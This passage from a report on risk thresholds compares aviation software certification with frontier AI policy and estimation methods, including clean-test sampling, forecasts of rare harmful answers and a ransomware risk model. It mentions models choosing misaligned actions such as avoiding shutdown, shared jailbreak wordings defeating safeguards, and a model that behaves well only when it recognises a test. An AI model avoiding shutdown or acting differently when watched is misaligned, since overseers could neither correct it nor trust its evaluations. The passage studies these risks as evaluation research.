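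A probability of 0.99 may not be good enough, since it leaves a 1 percent chance that the program contains a dangerous fault. If an aircraft had 20 independent level A programs, each with p = 0.99, the probability that all of them were free of dangerous faults would be only about 82 percent (0.99^20).

Service experience can strengthen the prediction. Suppose a program has completed N flights without failure, and let x be the chance that a faulty program would have got this far. The probability that it completes another N is

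(p + (1 − p)x²) ÷ (p + (1 − p)x).

Nobody knows x, but we can look for its worst value. If x is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it probably won't appear in the next N flights either. If x is close to 0, the fault would almost certainly have appeared already. The lowest result comes when x is about one half. With p = 0.9, it is

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.97.

An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the program is fault-free can therefore put the probability of another N flights without failure at 97 percent or more. Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who knew nothing about the program beforehand, could put it at only 50 percent.

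This result applies only when the future period is about as long as the past one. Flight tests before certification might provide 1,000 flights, whereas all the aircraft of a successful type may make 100 million to a billion over their lives. Rushby and his colleagues argue that a regulator doesn't need to predict that far ahead. Only a few aircraft enter service at first, so the regulator needs confidence in perhaps six months of their flights. If those flights pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. The regulator therefore relies most on assurance at the beginning, and gradually more on service experience.

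Software updates disrupt this gradual process. A new version has no service record of its own, but airlines can install it across a large existing fleet. If 6,000 aircraft each make four flights a day, they complete 1,000 flights in one hour. By the end of that hour, the new version has flown more total hours with passengers than it did in a typical test programme. Airlines could reduce the problem by installing updates on a few aircraft first, but this would delay any safety improvement for the rest.

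Flight controls work continuously instead of responding to separate demands. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, therefore adapt Littlewood's argument about a complex system with a simple backup. Engineers measure how often the complex channel misses a deadline for producing an output, and argue that the simple one never will. If the complex channel misses a deadline once in 10,000 hours, and the simple one has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the average rate at which both miss the same deadline is at most

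10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7 per hour.

Burns and Littlewood limit their claim to timing failures and assume the deadlines are right. If engineers set a deadline too late for stable flight, both channels could meet it and the aircraft could still crash.

All these calculations need a defensible value for the probability that a program is fault-free or perfect. Rushby and his colleagues suggest asking certifiers, for example, how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. Researchers could also count how many such systems have been in service without that kind of failure. Rushby and his colleagues acknowledge that both approaches have weaknesses. Certifiers would be giving opinions, and a system that hasn't failed so far may still contain a fault that rarely causes failures.

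The estimate must also cover mistakes in the requirements. An assessor who checked only how well the MCAS code followed its requirements could have given it a high probability of being fault-free. For a realistic estimate, the assessor would also have had to judge whether a single sensor was enough and how quickly pilots would respond, neither of which a software level measures.

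## Who wants numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI?

Several researchers want regulators or developers to set a numerical limit on the risk a frontier AI system may pose, but few have proposed a figure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a limit on the probability of human extinction. Others explain how to choose a limit and leave the figure to governments and companies. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. SaferAI graded the policies of twelve developers in December 2025, and none of the twelve had stated the risk it would accept as a probability.

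### A limit on extinction

In a press article, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell argues that if a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year is acceptable, an acceptable chance of extinction must be one in 100 million to one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

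Russell gives no time span for the extinction limit, though the comparison with meltdowns suggests a year. His conclusion also implies an estimate of the present risk:

10^-8 × 100,000 = 10^-3 per year.

The stricter limit and the larger multiplier give the same result. The article reports that the chief executives of Google and Anthropic put the probability of catastrophe from AI at 10 and 25 percent, respectively. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 1,000 per year, which would fit Russell's figures. If the same risk were concentrated in the next decade, the yearly risk would be ten times higher.

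Russell relies on judgement to get from a risk limit for meltdowns to one for extinction. He sets the acceptable probability of extinction 10 to 100 times lower than that of a meltdown, although extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people. With a world population of about eight billion, an extinction limit of 10^-8 per year still allows 80 expected deaths per year.

Industrial limits are usually much stricter by that measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a review of the limits that different industries and countries set for accidents killing 1,000 people. The acceptable probability ranged from 10^-6 to 10^-11 per year. Even the loosest of these permits an average of only 0.001 deaths per year. Holding extinction to the same average would take a limit of about

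0.001 ÷ (8 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-13 per year.

The comparison is rough because some industrial limits cover a single installation. Anyone who also counted the loss of future generations would want an even stricter limit.

### What a threshold has to specify

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies reduced them. They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Berkeley, recommends such thresholds.

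SaferAI wants every developer to choose the largest risk it will accept and state it as a probability and a severity of harm. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain why in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A developer that states no limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that level or notice when it rises.

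Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describe in more detail what such a limit must contain. Under their template, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They leave both amounts blank. They also mention a company that accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with a model's help, but only to illustrate that every release involves accepting some risk.

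| Source | Harm | Limit | Period or unit | Which risk counts? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Human extinction | 10^-8 to 10^-9 | Year, by implication | Total risk from AI | Proposed |
| Koessler and colleagues | Economic damage from cybercrime | Left blank | 12 months may suit | Increase caused by one system | Template |
| Koessler and colleagues | Someone acquires a biological weapon | 0.01 percent | One decision to release a model | Increase caused by one system | Illustration, not a proposal |
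| Stelling and colleagues | Each type of risk the developer covers | Developer states a probability and a severity | Developer decides | Developer decides | Request to developers |
| British nuclear regulator | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10^-4; broadly acceptable below 10^-6 | Plant-year | Total risk from the plant | In use |
| FAA | Catastrophic failure condition | 10^-9 | Flight hour | Each failure condition, with no rate for software | In use |

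Aviation limits the probability of a single failure condition to 10^-9 per hour, which adds up to about 9 × 10^-6 over a year of continuous operation. Russell's looser figure of 10^-8 per year is therefore nearly 900 times stricter than the aviation limit.

Limits on the increase from one system raise a further problem. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each model adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of a biological attack. Every model meets a limit of 0.01 points, but together they could add

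20 × 0.0001 = 0.002,

or one chance in 500 per year. Concorde's certifiers had to assume a number of failure conditions before they could divide their total limit among them. A regulator with a limit on total harm from AI would likewise have to guess how many models would share it.

When AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in risk, but they don't settle on a baseline. It could be a world without AI, or one that already contains the developer's earlier models and those of its competitors. If each developer compares its new model with everything already on sale, every model can stay under the limit while the total risk keeps rising. Including models that competitors are expected to release would be worse, because a company could justify its own recklessness by saying it expects the same from others.

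The scope of a limit matters too. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same and simplified licensing. Concorde's certifiers had done the opposite, dividing a total into separate shares.

A time limit can also leave out the harm that most concerns a regulator. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may fit the business cycle, but note that terrorists might need several years to develop a biological weapon. A regulator who counted only the first year's harm would miss such an attack, even if the model had made it possible.

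### The case for limits, and their limits

Koessler and colleagues are drawn to risk thresholds mainly because they concern harm to society. Developers now rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which set safeguards become required. A capability threshold may require safeguards for an ability that turns out to be harmless. Developers may also tolerate much more risk from one ability than from another without noticing, because they have no common unit for comparing the two. A risk threshold stated in expected deaths or financial losses would give them one.

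Estimates alone could provide that consistency, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. A threshold adds an obligation to act on the estimate. It also makes the developer decide how much risk is acceptable before it has a finished model and a strong financial reason to release it. Since the developer can choose its own safeguards, the regulator doesn't have to prescribe measures that may soon be out of date. But the regulator needs enough expertise to check the developer's estimate, and may have to produce its own.

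The main objection to numerical thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Developers have few past incidents to learn from and a poor understanding of why their systems fail. Although they know what their models can do, they know less than governments about who might misuse them.

Another objection is that the maker of a general-purpose model, like a supplier of electricity, can't foresee every use or answer for every consequence. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem, since causing a harm isn't always enough to make someone liable for it. A regulator could limit the threshold to single events that cause great harm, and exclude cases where another company built the harmful product from the model.

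Setting the threshold also requires a view on the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues reply that developers already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model. That is a good reason to debate the choices in public, but it does not make the risk estimates more reliable.

Most regulators seem to have avoided the difficulty by copying one another. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, but the frequency they accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people differs by a factor of 100,000. Maritime regulators were more systematic. They used airline revenues to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for the risk of one death, then applied that ratio to shipping. The same calculation would be hard to defend for AI, because company revenues would not include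 benefits such as scientific discoveries.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions without determining them. A developer would first choose an acceptable level of risk. It would then build a risk model, which describes the steps from a hazard to a harm, and use it to estimate how capable an AI model could be before its risk exceeded that level. That estimate would become the capability threshold, and the developer would base its decisions mainly on capability tests. If the AI model exceeded the risk threshold, the developer might still have to run more tests or notify a regulator with the power to block the release.

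The FAA also combines calculation with judgement, but it often uses judgement to make approval harder. Under Koessler and colleagues' scheme, judgement can make approval easier, because a developer may keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimates if it distrusts those estimates or expects large benefits. This discretion is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also makes it easy for a developer to dismiss an estimate it dislikes. Koessler and colleagues encourage developers to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, but think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to define them.

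### What experts told the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, helped to survey experts on thresholds for advanced AI in September and October 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and that 166 took part. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements.

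Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes. They also agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a developer has crossed a threshold, and that governments should be able to enforce thresholds. But they thought reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking. These views count against a binding numerical limit for now, since outsiders can't verify compliance without a reliable estimate. Respondents were also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but Schuett and colleagues don't list this among the qualities that drew general agreement.

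The survey does not show whether experts favour thresholds at all. Schuett and colleagues did not ask them directly, and acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Some participants nevertheless doubted that thresholds were the right tool.

At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought AI developers and researchers together with representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, discusses the comparison with other industries under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that frontier AI is new and keeps changing, that few incidents have been recorded, and that a general-purpose system could cause harm in many ways. Others objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people first discussed thresholds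 for it.

The reply shows that newness alone doesn't rule out a numerical limit. But even before engineers had much experience of reactors, they could estimate the failure rates of a new reactor's pumps, valves and circuits from similar parts elsewhere. A new AI model has no comparable parts on which to base such an estimate.

Another weakness of the aviation comparison is that the FAA doesn't apply the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour to software, the part of an aircraft that an AI model most resembles. The OECD's account uses this limit as its example of a precise threshold, and Koessler and colleagues cite it too.

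Participants also warned against applying one standard to every danger. Investigators have dealt with cybercrime for a long time, for example, but have very little experience of AI systems acting outside human control. A numerical threshold can also make a value judgement look like a technical finding.

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compare whole systems of risk management in nuclear energy and aviation with those for AI, rather than concentrating on particular thresholds. They therefore avoid assuming that numerical thresholds are the part of those systems worth borrowing.

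### What laws and official codes require

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A voluntary code of practice from the European Commission sets out one way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to comply with the Act. The code's chairs expected only about 5 to 15 developers to fall under its *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A developer that signs the code must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from its model. The estimate may be a range of percentages and financial losses, or a word such as "moderate". The developer must then define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may add risk estimates to these tiers but doesn't have to.

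The developer also has to explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed some of the model's abilities or users find ways around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. Before release, it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

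These provisions set no maximum probability. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But they must decide in advance, which should stop them from relaxing the standard just before a release. A developer may revise its framework later but must record how and why.

The European code requires risks to be "acceptable" and lets the developer decide what that means. Aviation's central safety rule doesn't contain a figure either, but the FAA supplies one in its guidance. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles suggest one in a footnote.

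The AI Act does set a number for computing power. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. This threshold determines which developers have extra duties, but does not limit how much harm they may risk.

American policy also lets developers set their own risk tolerances. Koessler and colleagues note that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that organisations define these tolerances but gives little guidance on how to do so. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, the policies that link a model's capabilities to tests and safeguards. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. These fines can enforce only what the developer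 wrote, so the state cannot use them to enforce a probability that the framework doesn't state.

### What developers say they will accept

SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Two researchers scored each criterion from 0 percent, for a subject the developer didn't mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment, and two others reviewed the scores.

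Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework combining the best commitment from any developer on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. Developers did especially badly on stating a risk tolerance, where only three scored 10 percent or more, and Anthropic was not one of them.

| Developer | Overall score | Score for stating a risk tolerance | Harm named in the framework |
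|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21% | 22% | Catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% | "Heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition |

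The figures from OpenAI and xAI describe only severity. OpenAI does not state how likely the deaths of thousands would have to be before it withheld a model, so its definition is consistent with a threshold of one in ten or one in a billion. None of the twelve developers explained how it had chosen its tolerance, and almost none sought outside advice or public input.

Two of the frameworks had also already made the problem of the shifting baseline part of company policy, by letting a developer's requirements depend on what its competitors did. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the existing risk. OpenAI had a similar clause.

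The grades measure written commitments, and a developer may be more careful in private than its framework suggests, or may fail to do what it promised. SaferAI also considers a stated probability essential, so a developer that sees such numbers as meaningless would score badly for leaving them out. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The version of Anthropic's policy that it graded was replaced in February 2026. These reservations affect the rankings more than the finding about probabilities, since anyone can check whether a published framework states a probability.

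### The risk of invented numbers

A strict limit may lead developers to produce low estimates instead of safer models. Koessler and colleagues list this among their main objections, because a company can use the uncertainty in a risk estimate to reach the answer it wants. Participants in the OECD survey shared this concern and added that a company might also underestimate the risk unintentionally. The Therac-25's fault tree included probabilities that had no support, which shows how easily analysts can write down such numbers.

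Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk estimate among several people. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much a model helps with the idea, acquiring materials, production, preparation and release. No single assessor could then easily steer the result. But multiplying the estimates can compound ordinary mistakes and make the total far too low. If five assessors each give their step a probability of 1 percent, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, the total is 10^-10. If the true probability of each step is 10 percent, the true total is 10^-5, which is 100,000 times higher.

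Experience could not expose such a mistake in time. By the formula for a clean test, it would take 300 million years without an extinction to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of extinction is below 10^-8 per year. A developer could therefore claim 10^-9 without ever facing contrary evidence, since an extinction would leave no one to collect it.

A supporter of strict limits can answer that the burden of proof is on the developer. If the developer can't justify a low risk estimate, the regulator should refuse permission, just as the FAA would refuse to certify an aircraft whose maker couldn't show it was safe. This would deal with invented numbers, provided the regulator could recognise them. But with a limit as low as Russell's, no developer could supply convincing evidence for any frontier model, dangerous or not. The limit would work as a ban, and the exact number would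 hardly matter.

Developers' estimates would be easier to check if the threshold covered more frequent and less severe harm. If a developer predicted that its model would add no more than one major cyberattack every ten years, and investigators traced three to it in the first year, the regulator would have good reason to reject the developer's next estimate.

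## Can a frontier model's risk be estimated well enough to test against a threshold?

A developer can measure how often its model gives a harmful answer, because it can ask the model millions of questions before release. Nobody can measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe this way, so researchers have to estimate it largely from expert judgement. In one detailed attempt, the top of the estimated range was about 200 times the bottom. A regulator could therefore test a limit on a model's failure rate, within bounds, but could rarely tell whether a developer had met a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

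### What a million clean queries establish

Suppose a developer sends its model a million queries, chosen at random from the kinds it will receive in use, and none of the answers is harmful. By the formula for a clean test, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than

3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3 × 10^-6 per query.

If users then send a billion queries a day, a model at that limit would give

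10^9 × 3 × 10^-6 = 3,000 harmful answers a day.

The true number could be much lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000 harmful answers a day. Ruling out more than one a day would take 3 billion queries with no harmful answers, and ruling out more than one a year would take about 1.1 trillion.

Language models still suit this kind of testing better than flight software does. The developer can start every query in a fresh conversation so that earlier queries don't affect later ones, much as engineers reset a reactor's protection system between simulated demands. The dispute over whether software has a failure probability also matters less, because a language model normally picks each word at random from weighted options. It may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. An AI agent that works on one task for hours is harder to test. Its earlier actions affect its later ones,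 so the whole task counts as a single trial, and a million such trials would be expensive.

Someone also has to judge the million answers, usually with another program. If that program misses nine out of ten harmful answers, finding none in a million supports a limit no lower than 30 in a million. The developer would have to measure the program's error rate before relying on the test.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

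Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a test of practical size would miss. Several of them work at Anthropic, whose models they tested. For each query, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether one occurred. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.001, and a tester who tried the query once would almost certainly record it as safe.

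The highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually effective query. Jones and colleagues found that this rise often follows a regular curve:

−log10 p(n) = c × n^(−k).

Here p(n) is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries. The constants c and k are fitted to the ten highest values in the test, and the curve is then extended to larger samples. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect a curve of this shape but does not guarantee it.

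For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10^-6 among 100 queries and 10^-4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The developer should therefore expect at least one of 100,000 queries to obtain a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, even though the highest rate in the test was once in 10,000.

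To test the method, the researchers had a language model write many queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. This is an important advantage because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

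Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their method correctly predicted when some query would succeed in more than half of its attempts 75 percent of the time. They also forecast how many sets of instructions would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

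Individually weak queries can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 10^-5, the chance that at least one produces a harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 10^-5)^100,000 ≈ 63 percent.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from a test of 1,000 queries to a day with a billion would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work at such scales, but checking it would require the enormous tests that the method is meant to replace. Butler and Finelli met the same difficulty when they extended a curve from debugging data to failure rates that nobody could observe.

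These forecasts are most useful when the limit is far from the estimate. If a developer forecasts one harmful answer in a billion queries and the limit is one in a million, the model would meet the limit even if the forecast were a hundred times too low. If the forecast is one in two million, an ordinary forecasting error could mean that the model exceeds the limit.

### From harmful answers to harm in society

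The number of harmful answers a model gives doesn't show whether the people receiving them can or will use them. A model could give 3,000 such answers a day to curious people who do nothing with them, or one to a group with the skill and equipment to use it. The count also misses attacks in which no single answer looks harmful. Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that attackers might combine several models, each of which has passed its own safety tests.

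Kasirzadeh evaluates developers' risk measurements by two standards from social science. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Two careful teams should get similar figures for how often a model answers a fixed set of harmful queries, so that measurement can be reliable. But it is not a valid measurement of catastrophic risk unless someone can show how harmful answers lead to catastrophes.

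A risk model is meant to supply that connection by estimating each step from hazard to harm. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed systematic methods for identifying and analysing AI risks, adapted from nuclear power and aviation, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes current attempts to quantify AI risk as nascent. One attempt it cites, by Righetti, uses historical studies, expert judgement and forecasting to turn tests of a model's abilities into estimates of the probability and damage of bioterrorism.

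### A risk model for ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Several of the researchers work at SaferAI, which graded developers' safety frameworks. Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to model because it happens often and companies and police publish some data about it.

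The researchers first defined who attacks whom, and how. In the scenario they document most fully, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a business with $10 million to $50 million in yearly revenue. The group breaks in through a flaw in a web application, copies confidential data, encrypts the victim's files and demands a ransom.

They then estimated the yearly harm from such attacks without any significant help from AI:

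groups × attacks per group × probability of success × damage per success

= 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

Even this baseline required a lot of guesswork. The researchers estimated the number of attacks per group in three ways. They got 150 a year from the time each attack takes, 350 from the recorded number of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay together. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

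The 6.4 percent probability of success is the product of the probabilities of separate steps, such as breaking in, gaining administrator rights and finding valuable data. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Each step's probability assumes that the attacker has succeeded so far, so the steps don't have to be independent. But a small change in every step's probability can greatly change the result. Nine steps that each succeed 74 percent of the time give an overall probability of about 7 percent. If AI raised each step to 84 percent, the overall probability would be about 21 percent.

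One outside figure gave some support to the baseline. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in the scenario, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million for 2024. The two figures are fairly close, but the baseline could still include too many attacks and too little success per attack, with the two errors cancelling out.

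To add the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. They asked cybersecurity experts to imagine that criminals had unrestricted use of an AI model that could solve a given task but nothing harder. The experts then estimated each uncertain factor in the risk model, such as the chance of breaking in or the number of groups.

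The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each. The experts made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them.

Because this process is slow and expensive, the human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, which involved ransomware. For the other eight, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts with different specialities. They also used these simulated experts for the ransomware scenario to compare their answers with those of the human experts.

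In the last step, a computer simulation picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. It did this 100,000 times. The table gives the results from the simulated experts for the ransomware scenario, assuming that the criminals had the best AI models of October 2025. Each range contains 90 percent of the simulated values.

| Factor | Best estimate without AI | Range with AI |
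|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4 to 58 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 71 to 588 |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Victim's cost of recovery | $650,000 | $280,000 to $1.8 million |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 12% to 63% |
| Average ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $190,000 to $1.1 million |
| Total harm per year | $102 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |

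The highest total is about 200 times the lowest. This spread reflects uncertainty about how the AI's abilities would affect real crime, not about what it could do on the benchmarks, because every simulated expert received the same information about that. The most common result was about $103 million, almost the same as the baseline, but the two are not strictly comparable. The baseline multiplies single best guesses, whereas the simulation draws from whole ranges, some of them very lopsided.

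### How far the experts disagreed

The human experts predicted a much larger increase in ransomware harm from AI than the simulated experts did. Their estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten. The two sets of experts gave similar probabilities for individual steps, differing by less than 6 percent on average. Most of the disagreement was about quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attacker groups or the damage per attack. A few very high estimates also pulled the human experts' average far above their typical answer.

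*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot study, helps to explain why experts disagree. It covered only one step of an attack on a large company, the development and use of malicious software. The experts were told to assume a 25 percent chance of success without AI. They split into two groups and had 15 minutes to consider each of five Cybench tasks.

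For the hardest task, which had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours, the final estimates in the first group were 70, 70 and 75 percent. The two remaining experts in the second group both gave 38 percent. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such a task would help them a great deal. The second group thought that solving self-contained puzzles is weak evidence of being able to help with a real attack, which is messier, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Discussion had brought the estimates within each group closer together, but the two groups still disagreed widely.

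The sample was tiny, and the researchers had to exclude two experts who had misunderstood the question. But the disagreement was about substance, and testing the AI model on more puzzles would not have resolved it. The researchers recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a realistic task with and without AI. Such a study could show directly which group was closer to the truth, at least for AI models that already exist.

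Simulated experts reduce the cost of these studies but introduce new errors. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, their answers implied that AI would reduce the total harm. The reason they gave was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts had given narrower ranges than the baseline and left out some of its very high values, which lowered the average even where they predicted little change. The way the ranges are filled in can therefore affect whether AI appears to increase or reduce harm.

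The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes four tests of the simulated experts. The researchers checked whether the simulated experts could judge how hard tasks were, expected more harm from more capable AI, responded sensibly to stronger attackers or defences, and gave answers that followed the same trends as human experts' answers. None of these tests compares a forecast with attacks that later happened. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in real attacks, and they advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

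Catastrophes would be even harder to estimate. If nobody has ever carried out a certain kind of attack, the baseline number of attacks is zero, and multiplying it by any increase due to AI still gives zero. The researchers also say that threats nobody has thought of would need an entirely different method.

The ransomware model produces an average yearly loss, which can obscure the risk of a catastrophe. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster has the same average as a certain loss of $100 million from ordinary crime. A regulator who wants to limit catastrophic risk needs to know the probability that harm will exceed some level. That probability depends on rare and extreme losses, which Murray and colleagues say experts find hard to judge by intuition.

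### Why a test result may not last

Engineers can forecast pump failures from past records, but this works less well for AI models, partly because people who want to misuse a model search for new ways to make it fail and can share what they find. Suppose a certain wording defeats a model's safeguards but would appear only once in ten million ordinary queries. A test of a million queries would miss it about 90 percent of the time. If someone then posts the wording online and 10,000 people use it each day, the model will give 10,000 harmful answers a day, even though a test with no failures had seemed to rule out more than 3,000 a day.

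Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only against attackers who did not adapt to the model's answers. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their risk model because reports from 2025 indicated that determined attackers could still bypass those of frontier models. Criminals also adapt to their victims and the police. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' files, but increasingly relies on theft alone. One industry survey found that the mean ransom had risen 2.6-fold in a year, and its next edition reported that the average payment had halved, so an estimate based on either year would soon have been wrong.

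AI models also change quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20 percent of the tasks on Cybench, and by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 to 60 percent. As with a repaired flight program, a clean record for one version is weak evidence about the next. But unlike aircraft engineers, who can't repeat decades of flying, an AI developer can repeat a million short queries on each new version.

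Risk models can account for some of these changes. If experts have already estimated the harm from a model that can solve a particular task, researchers can reuse those estimates when such a model appears. This works only up to the hardest task in the benchmark. Once AI models can solve every task, their scores no longer show which is more capable. A model can also become more useful to an attacker without retraining if, as Kasirzadeh notes, users connect it to other software or give it more computing power for each answer.

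People may also start using a model for new purposes. Kasirzadeh warned in 2024 that the queries a model receives after release may differ substantially from those in its safety tests and cause unexpected failures. A developer can reduce this problem by taking test queries from earlier use or from a small trial release. Jones and colleagues point out that such data still can't show how use will change, and that users may take a model into new settings as its abilities grow. Suppose a developer tests a model on a million requests for advice and finds no failures, and businesses then let it operate their computers. The test would provide little evidence about whether the model deletes files it shouldn't.

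The sampling calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Given exactly the same input, it would. But test queries are seldom exactly like real ones, and a capable model might recognise a test from small clues, such as an invented company or an unrealistically simple computer network. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the unrecognised tests provide evidence. When it recognises a share d of N clean tests, the limit at 95 percent confidence becomes

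3 ÷ (N × (1 − d)).

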